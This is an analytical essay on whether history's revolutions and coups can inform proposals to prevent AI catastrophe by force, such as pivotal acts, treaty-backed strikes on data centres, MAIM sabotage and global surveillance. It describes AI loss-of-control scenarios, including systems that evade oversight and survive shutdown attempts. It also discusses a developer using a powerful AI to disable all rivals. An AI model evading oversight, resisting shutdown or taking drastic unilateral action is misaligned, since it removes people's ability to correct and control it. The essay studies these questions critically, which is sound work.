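# What revolutionary history suggests about drastic unilateral action to prevent AI catastrophe

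## How past seizures of power can be compared with plans to stop dangerous AI

Some people who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to cause a catastrophe have proposed preventing it by force. Their plans range from a single decisive act by one AI developer to strikes on data centres and worldwide policing of computer chips. Groups have acted on similar reasoning before, against famine, tyranny or a rival's weapons. Some prevented the harm, but others set up governments that killed more people than the ones they replaced. Historians and political scientists have studied these episodes closely, so there is evidence on what tends to go wrong when a few people use force for a good purpose.

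AI catastrophe means human extinction, or a permanent, worldwide loss of human control, as a result of advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how people might lose control. AI systems would need abilities such as evading oversight, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut them down. They would also need a tendency to use those abilities against people, either because someone directed them to or because training had given them goals that nobody intended, which researchers call misalignment. And people would have to deploy them where they could do harm, for example with access to cloud computing or a power grid. Experts disagree sharply about this risk. Some find extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem first.

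Warnings about AI intensified in the autumn of 2026. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards (Associated Press, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, put the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision, and wrote that human actions over the next two to ten years would decide the outcome.

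### Why some people think politics is too slow

Among prominent forecasts, the shortest timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, a small group that publishes scenarios of AI development. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That would come close to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans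 at virtually all intellectual tasks.

A larger panel gave much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute polled AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records, in April and May 2026, and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked about a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

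These forecasts concern different milestones, and the panel answered before METR's report. The panel's forecasts may be too slow. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed, METR credited a model with 3.1 hours. But the forecasters who expect faster progress have also changed their dates considerably. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one member's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 after only three months. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting company, two of the group had moved their dates later during 2025. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) puts the probability of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and adds that a plan which works only if the crucial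 events come that soon is a bad plan. The same objection applies to an irreversible act whose only justification is a forecast date.

The dates matter because international agreement is slow. The United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy at the United Nations in 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. States began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty 22 years later, in 1968. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports that one explanation for the delay is that the superpowers first had to become vulnerable to each other. Governments have about the same amount of time now if the panel's median is right, but perhaps a year if the AI Futures Project is right.

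Still, people can think action is urgent without favoring force. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, and Irving also wants a pause. To support a pivotal act (one forceful act, usually carried out with powerful AI, that stops everyone else from building dangerous AI), a person must also believe that agreement will come too late and that force by a few will succeed.

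Revolutionaries have filled that gap by arguing that disaster is close, the authorities are idle, the cure is known, and only one group will administer it. One example is Lenin (1917), *The Impending Catastrophe and How to Combat It*, a pamphlet that the Bolsheviks' publisher brought out at the end of October 1917, as the party was taking power in Russia. Its first chapter begins, "Unavoidable catastrophe is threatening Russia." Lenin predicted that the railways would stop, and then the deliveries of coal and grain. Two of the opening chapters are titled "Complete Government Inactivity" and "Control Measures Are Known To All and Easy To Take". In an earlier article, *Impending Debacle*, Lenin had insisted that only his party's programme offered a way out.

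Someone who wants to stop AI by force has to make much the same argument, though there are differences. Lenin blamed the coming disaster on deliberate sabotage by capitalists and showed no doubt about the remedy, whereas Irving stresses how much remains unsettled. The resemblance doesn't prove either argument wrong. Russia's food crisis was real, and it continued half a year after the seizure of power, when Lenin (1918) wrote *On The Famine* to the workers of Petrograd about hunger in their city. This doesn't settle whether another government would have fed them better, which is harder to judge.

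### Kinds of forceful action

The historical cases fall into several groups, which differ in who acts and in what becomes of the government.

| Term | Who acts | What they do | What becomes of the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social revolution | Insurgents from below | Overthrow a government violently, then try to remake the social order | It falls, often along with the old elite |
| Coup | People inside the state, usually officers | Seize executive power illegally | The rulers change; most of the state stays |
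| Emergency powers | A government in office | Uses extra powers that a constitution or law allows during a declared crisis | It stays, with fewer limits |
| Preventive strike | Usually a state | Attacks to stop a danger that it expects later | The target's government may survive |
| Imposed regime change | A foreign state | Removes another country's government | Outsiders shape what follows |

A preventive strike differs from a pre-emptive one, which answers an attack that is about to happen. The other categories are harder to separate. The Bolsheviks took the capital much as coup plotters would, then carried out a social revolution. A government that refuses to give up its emergency powers has in effect staged a coup against its own constitution.

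Unilateral action, meaning action by one person, group or state without authorisation from the others it binds or harms, can occur in different rows of the table. A coup is always unilateral, but emergency powers need not be if an elected parliament grants them and can take them back. If a private company used powerful AI to disable its rivals, its action would not fit any row exactly. It would resemble a coup in the small number of people involved and a preventive strike in its purpose.

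### When a government counts as worse

A worse regime is a government that kills or represses more, or is harder to remove, than its predecessor or the likely alternative. Both comparisons are necessary. Suppose an old government killed 1,000 people a year and the new one kills 3,000, but without the seizure of power the country would have fallen into a civil war that killed 10,000 people a year. The seizure did harm compared with the past but saved lives compared with what would have happened otherwise.

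Nobody can observe the civil war that a seizure of power supposedly prevented. Defenders of the seizure can always imagine a terrible alternative and critics a mild one, so the comparison needs outside evidence, such as similar countries where nobody seized power, or plots that failed through luck. People can also disagree about which government counts as the predecessor. The Bolsheviks look better or worse depending on whether they are compared with the tsar, who fell in March 1917, or with the Provisional Government that followed him. The judgment also depends on the assumed alternative, which might be rule by an elected assembly or a general's dictatorship.

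Three measures make the test more concrete. The first is killings, as a share of the population and per year, including deaths from famines caused by policy. The second is repression short of killing, such as political imprisonment, party bans and censorship. The third is the number of years until power could change hands, through either an election the opposition could win or a parliament or court able to dismiss the ruler. It is better to report these measures separately than to add them into one score, because a government can do well on one and badly on another. For example, counting only deaths would miss how bad it is to have a dictator who kills few people but whom nobody can remove for forty years. The third measure matters especially for plans to stop dangerous AI, because some could produce lock-in, a state of affairs, good or bad, that nobody can reverse.

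With AI, the main dispute is over what would happen without the action. If a catastrophe is coming and the action would prevent it, almost any surviving government would be better than the catastrophe. This is the argument from extreme stakes. If no catastrophe is coming, the alternative is ordinary politics with a new technology, and the action should be judged by the same standards as past seizures of power.

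### Why the successes have to count

Studying only the famous disasters to learn why seizures of power go wrong makes any feature they share look like a cause. This is called selection on the outcome, because the cases were chosen for having ended badly. The table uses invented figures for 40 seizures of power, of which 10 produced a worse regime and 30 did not.

| Feature | Among the 10 failures | Among the 30 successes | Failure rate with the feature | Failure rate without it |
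|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small self-appointed group acted | 9 | 27 | 9 of 36 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| No outside body could remove the group | 8 | 6 | 8 of 14 (57%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |

Small groups failed no more often than large ones. They account for nine in ten failures because they were common among all the cases, so a historian who studied only the failures would wrongly blame group size. The lack of an outside check was slightly less common among the failures than small groups were, but cases without a check failed seven times as often as cases with one.

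Even a list that includes the successes can mislead. Countries in deep crisis may be more likely both to accept unchecked rulers and to suffer massacres, in which case the crisis would explain both. Comparing a few closely matched cases can therefore be more useful than compiling a long list. Successes are also easier to overlook, because when a preventive strike works, the danger never appears and later observers may doubt that it existed. But it is just as easy to give successes too much weight. An admirer of George Washington could base a theory of benign revolution on one man who gave up power.

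### Seven conditions to test

The following conditions are hypotheses about what separates failures from successes, and some may turn out to be as uninformative as the small group in the invented table.

1. A small, self-appointed group acts. Its members chose one another and probably share the same mistakes. But the officers who overthrew Portugal's dictatorship in 1974 were such a group too, and the country held free elections a year later.

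2. No outside body can remove the group. Good intentions then have to last unaided, and people who rise against corrupt rulers may be corrupted in their turn, a pattern for which *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* offers an evolutionary explanation.

3. The action destroys independent power centres, meaning the courts, parliaments, armies, churches, firms, unions and parties able to resist or remove a ruler. A group may begin without any check on it and still face one later if these survive.

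4. The action provokes armed resistance or foreign war. War gives a new government reasons to conscript, requisition and hunt for traitors. Cause may also run the other way, since brutal governments provoke more resistance.

5. The action has no end date. A date helps only if somebody can enforce it, so this condition may matter little apart from the second.

6. Outsiders cannot check the danger that justifies the action. They then cannot tell whether it was ever real, or when it has passed. AI has this problem already. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates the evidence for such scenarios as weak, but puts this down to immature methods of evaluation and not to low risk. When METR reported on Anthropic's acceleration, even Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, had to work from the redacted version,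 although the investigators were her colleagues.

7. The aim expands from one task to remaking society. Lenin's pamphlet set out to prevent a famine. In a passage that appears in *In Defence of October*, he went on to demand "the compulsory organisation of the whole population in consumers' societies". A programme to stop dangerous AI could grow in the same way, from a few large data centres to all computing.

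An observer could check the first, second, fifth and sixth conditions before anyone acts, by reading a plan and asking who could stop it. The other three appear mostly afterwards, so they are less useful as warnings. The third also overlaps with the test itself. Abolishing the courts and parliament itself makes a ruler harder to remove, so a finding that such rulers are harder to remove would be close to circular. Killings are therefore the informative measure for the third condition.

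Seven conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, and there have been far fewer social revolutions than that. Such evidence can rule out a condition that is equally common among the successes, but it is much less useful for ranking the remaining conditions.

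## Proposals for forceful action against dangerous AI

People who propose using force against dangerous AI disagree about who should do so. Some would leave it to one AI developer, others to a treaty organisation, a single government or a worldwide police system. Their plans can be compared with past seizures of power by asking who acts, who authorises the action, who could stop it, how long it lasts and what powers it leaves behind. Few proponents answer all five questions.

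### Pivotal acts

The term "pivotal act" originally meant an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, whether or not it involves force. This definition comes from *Pivotal act*, a page on Arbital, a website where Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out ideas about making AI safe. Curing cancer would not count. Copying fifty researchers' brains into software might count if the copies ran 10,000 times faster than life, because each week would give them about 190 years to work on AI safety. By late 2021, researchers were using the term for good events that "upset the current gameboard". Most people now use it to mean something like one of Arbital's listed examples, an AI that stops every hostile superintelligence from arising. The same list includes a world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies,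 but only as a borderline case.

The best-known example of the narrower meaning is from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across a wide range of tasks. Yudkowsky expected five more developers to have an AI able to destroy the world within two years of the first, so a careful developer could not save the world just by keeping its own system safe. It would have to stop the others, for example by melting all GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He said he didn't advocate this, because he thought tiny machines that find and melt chips all over the world would be needlessly hard to make safe. He used the example only to show roughly how much power a pivotal act requires. He also argued that no weak pivotal act exists, because anything able to stop every other developer is too powerful to be harmless.

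Melting the chips once would not be enough, because factories would make more and governments would treat the developer as an enemy. When critics raised this online, one defender of pivotal acts agreed that melting the GPUs would not count as one unless something also prevented people from replacing them. The developer would therefore have to monitor chip production everywhere, and perhaps defeat any army that tried to interfere. The single act would become a form of rule, which would have to last until somebody found a way to build superintelligence safely. Nobody outside the group could dismiss its members or check whether anyone had found a safe method.

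Nate Soares of MIRI defended action by a small group in *Don't Leave Your Fingerprints on the Future* (2022). He would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but he sees none, so he thinks the task falls to whoever can act when the danger arrives. He also doubts that a committee would do it well. Soares accepts that it would be wrong for a few people to decide how the future goes, and he compares fixing today's values forever to the Romans fixing theirs 2,000 years ago. He argues that the group should prevent the catastrophe and otherwise leave humanity free. The group would in effect be promising to give up power, with no safeguard except its own intention to do so.

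Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, objects that such a plan does harm before anyone carries it out. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) he reports meeting at least a dozen people who seriously wanted AI developers to shut down their rivals by force. A company with that aim would need staff who tolerate hostility toward the rest of the world, and other organisations would stop cooperating with it. New employees with ordinary opinions would start to look like potential traitors. The company would have good reason to keep its plan secret, but people who left would tell competitors, who would then fear for their property and physical safety, race harder and take more risks. Once the company had a powerful system, its team would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

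Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak pivotal act exists, and sees this as a reason for nobody to attempt a pivotal act alone. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he proposes instead a "pivotal process" in which many states and companies each carry out part of the change. He imagines a much more secure internet with devices that could disable any hardware running rogue AI. It would be a pivotal act if one institution built all of this, but several countries could instead design and install the parts in their own jurisdictions, so that the world changed piece by piece and no single group controlled the whole system. Critch wants humanity to be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, but he doesn't want AI developers to prepare for this. He thinks they should instead show their surprising capabilities to influential outsiders, who could then help to regulate them.

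In a comment on the second post, Yudkowsky replied that Critch had made the same force sound milder by leaving it vague. He said somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and deal with countries that refused, and he asked what violence Critch had in mind against those countries and who would control it. Another reader asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected rogue AI was in China. These are good objections to the example, which Critch offered only as a sketch. But dividing the power could still make a difference, since a state that controlled the devices on its own territory could refuse to use them.

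John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that Critch had listed the problems of acting alone without comparing them with the difficulty of getting governments to agree. Governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, even though the danger of plagues is widely understood. Wentworth thought, without offering a calculation, that aiming for a unilateral act raised the chance of success by "multiple orders of magnitude", even after counting the reactions it would provoke. That means a factor of at least 100, which implies that the cooperative route has at most a 1% chance of success. Critch answered that people who assess only the act itself keep ignoring the fear and panic that would build up beforehand. They disagree largely about how soon governments would respond to evidence, and a reader who is less pessimistic than Wentworth about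 that has little reason to accept the risks of a pivotal act.

### Worldwide limits by treaty

Yudkowsky has since focused his public work on persuading governments. His TIME article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down* (2023) calls for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would track every GPU sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. These are coercive global controls, meaning worldwide limits on AI development backed by surveillance, seizure or military force.

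MIRI later drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and forbid research that leads toward superintelligence. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) briefly summarises the treaty as confining the specialised chips for large AI systems to a limited number of data centres, where they would run only under international supervision. The limits would have no fixed end date. They would last until AI development could proceed without the risk of catastrophe, and much would depend on who judged when that was possible. The drafters acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

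Yudkowsky wrote the essay in April 2026, partly to explain why this kind of force differs from ordinary violence. He argues that in a well-run state, force comes from a few known sources and follows rules that people can learn, so someone who pays taxes can be confident that the police won't come for the money. He wants the force behind a treaty to be equally "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", even when it is used against North Korea, which may have about 50 nuclear bombs. If North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks the United States and China should tell it plainly to shut the site down, and destroy the site with conventional weapons if diplomacy failed. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack. He also thinks vague warnings are dangerous, and cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook British diplomatic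 politeness for weakness.

Opponents have described these proposals as a call to bomb or even "nuke" data centres. Yudkowsky rejects both descriptions. He proposed that states use strikes to protect an existing ban, and he sees no reason ever to use a nuclear weapon for that. He is right about the wording, but the TIME article did accept a risk of nuclear war, and the target it described was a country outside the agreement. Such a country has not authorised others to use force against it, so the coalition acts unilaterally toward it, however many members the coalition has and however clearly it warns the country. Yudkowsky notes that laws can be predictable and still terribly unjust.

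A reader of the essay objected that when the English Parliament fought Charles I, it justified itself by its loyalty to rules that the Crown was breaking, so the state was the less predictable side. States that exempt their own rulers from the rules can use force as capriciously as any outlaw. If this is right, a treaty body would not earn trust just because its members are governments. It would need rules that also bound its most powerful members, and the draft is obviously weak here because no one could easily enforce the limits against the United States or China.

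Critics also claim that a worldwide ban would require a worldwide tyranny. Yudkowsky answers that people in the 1940s and 1950s made the same prediction about nuclear weapons, and that states then slowed their spread without a world dictatorship. The precedent is encouraging, but the commercial pressure is much greater for AI. Yudkowsky himself says Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, was worth $4.5 trillion because buyers wanted more chips than it could sell.

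Members of the US Congress have proposed domestic versions. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is milder. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reports that it would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of these measures would not take effect for 18 months. Neither bill had become law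 by early December 2026.

Courts can strike down an American statute and a later Congress can repeal it, while a pivotal act has no such checks. But a statute leaves other countries free to continue developing AI. Yudkowsky made this objection to the people behind a proposed national ban on new data centres, who then added a rule against exporting GPUs to countries without similar regulations. The bills are some evidence for Critch's view that outsiders would respond once they saw what AI could do. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found critical security flaws in every major operating system and browser. But drafting a bill takes a politician little effort, and Wentworth could fairly point out that governments have still not agreed to stop anything.

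### Violence by individuals

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and prosecutors filed a criminal complaint against a suspect. Yudkowsky wrote in his essay that leaders of the movement against superintelligence were begging their supporters not to be violent. One reader had heard that two protest groups, PauseAI and Stop AI, had already rejected the suspect's open interest in violence.

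Yudkowsky argues that such attacks could not work, regardless of their morality. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close it, Google would replace him. If one company collapsed, others would buy its chips, and if a researcher died, someone else would make the same discovery a few months later. In his view, shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. The attacks also lose the sympathy of the public and politicians, whose support a treaty needs. He adds that nonviolent movements have a better record, a statistical claim that needs separate evidence.

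One reader objected that this missed an attacker's probable reasoning, which is that Altman is helping to drive the race, so removing him gains time. The argument still applies, because an attacker who gained a few weeks would have to explain what anyone would do with them, and the public hostility could easily lose more time than that.

The point about replacements doesn't apply to a pivotal act. A developer whose AI destroyed every GPU on Earth and stopped people from making more would leave no competitor to take over. So someone could accept all of Yudkowsky's reasoning about futility and still favour this kind of unlawful force. His other argument still applies, because people would be right to fear force they could neither predict nor avoid, from a private company that answered to no law. The case against a pivotal act has to rest on that fear and on the chance that the AI or its owners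 would do something terrible.

### Action by one state or bloc

Governments could also act without waiting for a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts that they would. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates their argument that a great power would fear for its survival if a rival alone developed superintelligence, and so would launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centres, or even strike the computing and energy facilities that training requires. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. Each side holds back because it expects the other to sabotage any attempt to race ahead.

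Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack that everyone can see, but under MAIM a state has to act before superintelligence exists, using whatever its spies can learn about the rival's progress. If it struck too early, it might start a war over a project that was going to fail, and if it waited too long, it might face an AI that could defend itself. Only the government that ordered the strike would have authorised it. A single strike would not end the threat, because the target could rebuild.

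Other strategists want democracies to get so far ahead that no rival could threaten them. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure the supply of chips, keep them from adversaries, use AI to gain military superiority, and share the benefits with countries that supported it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how similar ideas spread among US officials after the release of ChatGPT. These officials came to expect that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would dominate the rest permanently. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies have a brief opportunity to pull ahead in computing power. They estimate that the biggest American technology companies are spending about $670 billion on it that year.

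Building data centres affects who could use force later, though it isn't itself a use of force. A coalition with an unbeatable lead would have much the same opportunity as the single developer in Yudkowsky's example. Voters in its member countries could still check its power by replacing their governments, but people elsewhere would have no say.

Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, doubts that AGI would bring such dominance automatically. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), which he wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, he argues that a state would first have to turn the technology into wealth and influence, which could prove unworkable. He also finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's agenda but is not yet the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley.

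The press coverage was mostly about bombing. The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, attributed the instruction to Stokes himself. Wilkins (2026) used a more careful verb, "consider", in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, described the strikes as a recommendation.

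None of the nine recommendations in the summary of the CNAS report mentions strikes. The closest is an exercise in which officials would rehearse how and when to act against a Chinese AGI project. The report also recommends diplomatic channels with China and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first. But Wilkins quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions" and that sabotage by cyberattack might not provoke large-scale retaliation. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, he called strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. At an online event a week after the report came out, he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify such measures.

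Stokes asked officials to study strikes and warned them about the consequences, but did not recommend carrying any out. Collins's headline was wrong and Wilkins's was fair, though Wilkins wrongly writes in his article that Stokes assumes AGI is inevitable. Stokes imagines a world where AGI is close or already exists, without judging whether it will come.

Preparing for strikes can have effects even if nobody orders one. If Chinese officials learned that American agencies were assessing their data centres as targets, they would have reason to hide and defend them, much as Critch expected rival companies to do, and this would make the intelligence problem worse. Stokes allows that AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable". If so, officials could complete every exercise he recommends and still not know when to act.

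### Preventive policing and global governance

The broadest proposal concerns technology in general, not only AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventions to balls that humanity draws from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would by default destroy the civilisation that drew it. Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. If anybody could have built a bomb at home, a few people would have done so and cities could not have survived, but bombs turned out to need rare materials and large factories.

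Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states have limited ability to prevent crimes in advance, the world has limited ability to solve problems between states, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even if it left them worse off.

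Two of his remedies address the first two gaps. Very effective preventive policing would let a state stop almost anyone who began a forbidden activity. In his most extreme illustration, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious behaviour, and officers inspect whatever it flags. Effective global governance would deal with dangers that states themselves create, such as a weapon that gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. A race to build superintelligence could require both remedies if small groups eventually became able to build it. As long as building it takes enormous data centres, inspectors could monitor a few hundred buildings without monitoring people's homes.

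Critics often omit Bostrom's caveats. He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, not that he has shown it is true. He treats it as a reason to strengthen policing and governance, but one that other reasons could outweigh, and he warns that both measures could lead to abuse or a lasting global tyranny. In his illustration, people and software also monitor the officers, but these monitors are part of the system they are supposed to check. A single world authority would have no rival state to resist it, and the policing could not safely stop while people still knew how to make the dangerous technology.

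### How the proposals compare

The table shows how each proposal answers the five questions. Where an author left something open, the entry gives the most likely result.

| Proposal | Who acts | Who authorises it | Who could stop it | How long it lasts | Powers left behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | One developer with a powerful AI | Nobody outside the group | Probably nobody, once it works | Until superintelligence is safe to build | Control of chip production, and an AI that may be stronger than any army |
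| Critch's pivotal process | Many states and companies | Each state, for its own territory | Any participant, for its own part | Open | Shutdown devices with many different owners |
| MIRI's treaty | A coalition led by the US and China | The states that sign | Either leading power, by leaving | Until AI development is safe | Chip tracking and a few supervised data centres |
| US bills | Federal agencies | Congress | Courts or a later Congress | Until repeal | A new department, or evaluators inside companies |
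| Sabotage under MAIM | A rival great power | Its own government | The target, through defences or threats | As long as the race continues | Standing forces for sabotage |
| Decisive lead by democracies | A coalition of governments | Its members' governments | Their voters | Open | Military superiority and control of chips |
| Bostrom's policing and governance | States and a global authority | Open | Monitors inside the system | Probably permanent | Surveillance of everyone |
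| Individual violence | One person | Nobody | The police | One attack | None |

The plans with the strongest checks also need the most parties to agree before they can start. A pivotal act needs only one company to agree, while MIRI's treaty needs at least two rival superpowers. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a year will therefore tend to favour the plans that are hardest to stop, which makes errors in the forecast especially harmful.

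A treaty could also lose its checks over time. It would gather the world's AI chips into a few data centres, making them much easier to supervise but also easier to seize. A government that expelled the inspectors from its territory could take over a large share of the computing power that the treaty had denied to everyone else.

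## Statistical studies of revolutions and the regimes they founded

Any plan that gives a few people control with no fixed end date depends on their giving it up later. Social revolutions are a good place to look for evidence on whether they would. Researchers have measured how long revolutionary governments last, how often revolutionary leaders commit mass killing, and whether armed or unarmed movements produce better governments. But researchers define revolution very differently. One list contains 20 revolutionary regimes since 1900, while another dataset covers 345 attempts at revolution, both successful and failed, over much the same period.

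### How long revolutionary governments last

The shorter list comes from Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020), whose *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* studied the authoritarian regimes of 1900 to 2015. Two of them, the political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, expanded the argument into a book, *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022). Its first chapter, *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, explains how they chose their cases. They started with 355 autocracies and kept those whose founders had taken power irregularly and from outside the state, and whose governments had tried to transform both the state and society. To catch revolutions that failed almost at once, they also checked 219 leaders who had ruled for less than a year and found two more cases, Finland in 1918 and Hungary in 1919, which brought the total to 20. The definition leaves out Nasser's Egypt,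 where officers inside the state led the changes, and the uprisings in Serbia, Ukraine and Tunisia, which left the state intact.

Seventy-one percent of the revolutionary regimes lasted at least thirty years, compared with 19 percent of the other autocracies. In any given year, the revolutionary regimes were barely a fifth as likely as the others to break down. The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020) gives an average lifespan of nearly 40 years for the revolutionary regimes and 15 years for the others.

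With so few cases, a handful of very old regimes could account for most of the difference. Lachapelle and colleagues tested this by removing the longest-lived ones in turn. The table shows their estimates converted into relative risks, so 43% means that a revolutionary regime's risk of breaking down was 43% of a comparable autocracy's. Both columns adjust for income, economic growth, population, and oil and gas production. The second also adjusts for whether a party, the army, a monarch or a single strongman dominated the regime.

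| Regimes removed | Relative risk of breakdown | Relative risk, also adjusting for regime type |
|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 29% | 43% |
| Mexico, the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam | 35% | 54% |
| The same four, plus Cuba and Algeria | 47% | 71% |

In the second column, the difference is no longer statistically significant once the four oldest regimes are removed. This is a harsh test because it removes regimes for having lasted. The adjustment may also hide part of the effect of revolution. Mexico's revolutionaries founded their ruling party fifteen years after taking power, and Cuba's took six years, so a strong party may be one way a revolution makes a regime last. The first column is therefore the better guide to the total effect, and there the difference remains statistically significant even without all six. The main analysis omitted Finland and Hungary because neither government reached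 a second calendar year. Adding them, with nothing removed, gives 35% and 52%.

Some other factor might cause both revolution and long rule. Levitsky and Way reply that revolutions happen where states are weak or collapsing, which ought to make the next government more fragile. That is a good answer about the state, but it doesn't account for the strength of the movement that takes it over. The Chinese Communists, for example, had fought for two decades before they governed the country. A party able to win such a war was already disciplined, and might have ruled for a long time even if it had come to power more easily.

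### How war makes some of them hard to remove

Levitsky and Way think the explanation is a chain of events that usually begins after revolutionaries seize power. A new revolutionary government is weak. In October 1917 the Bolsheviks had almost no forces outside Russia's big cities. Most governments in that position would look for allies and reassure investors, but revolutionaries tend to attack powerful interests straight away, because their ideology requires it and leads them to believe they will win in the end. The Bolsheviks abolished private property and refused to pay Russia's foreign debts. Cuba's new leaders tried to export armed revolution across Latin America in the 1960s, against the advice of their Soviet patrons.

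The people whom these measures hurt then fight back, often with foreign help. A civil or foreign war followed 17 of the 20 revolutions. If the government survives, the war changes it in three ways:

1. The leaders close ranks, because leaving now looks like treason. Trotsky despised Stalin, yet pledged loyalty to Stalin's ruling group even after it had shut him out.

2. The government builds a large army, usually from scratch, and gives the commands to its own comrades. Cuba's grew from 5,000 soldiers to 300,000. Stalin could purge 90% of his top officers in 1937–38 without any challenge from the army.

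3. The war supplies a reason and the means to destroy independent power centres. During Russia's civil war the Bolsheviks eliminated the rival socialist parties and what remained of the landowning class.

Dictators usually fall because their colleagues desert them, their officers stage a coup, or mass protests overwhelm them. A government that has come through this process has protected itself against all three. Soldiers overthrew only two of the 20 regimes, and the supplement by Lachapelle and colleagues indicates that revolutionary regimes faced coup attempts at a little over half the rate of other autocracies.

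Some revolutionary governments provoked a war and lost it. Romanian troops ended Hungary's revolutionary government after about four months. Vietnam removed the Khmer Rouge from Cambodia in 1979, and the United States removed the Taliban from Afghanistan in 2001. These three countries and Finland were small and exposed to foreign armies, whereas Russia, China and Iran were large enough for reckless governments to survive. But Levitsky and Way warn that four cases are too few to establish a firm rule.

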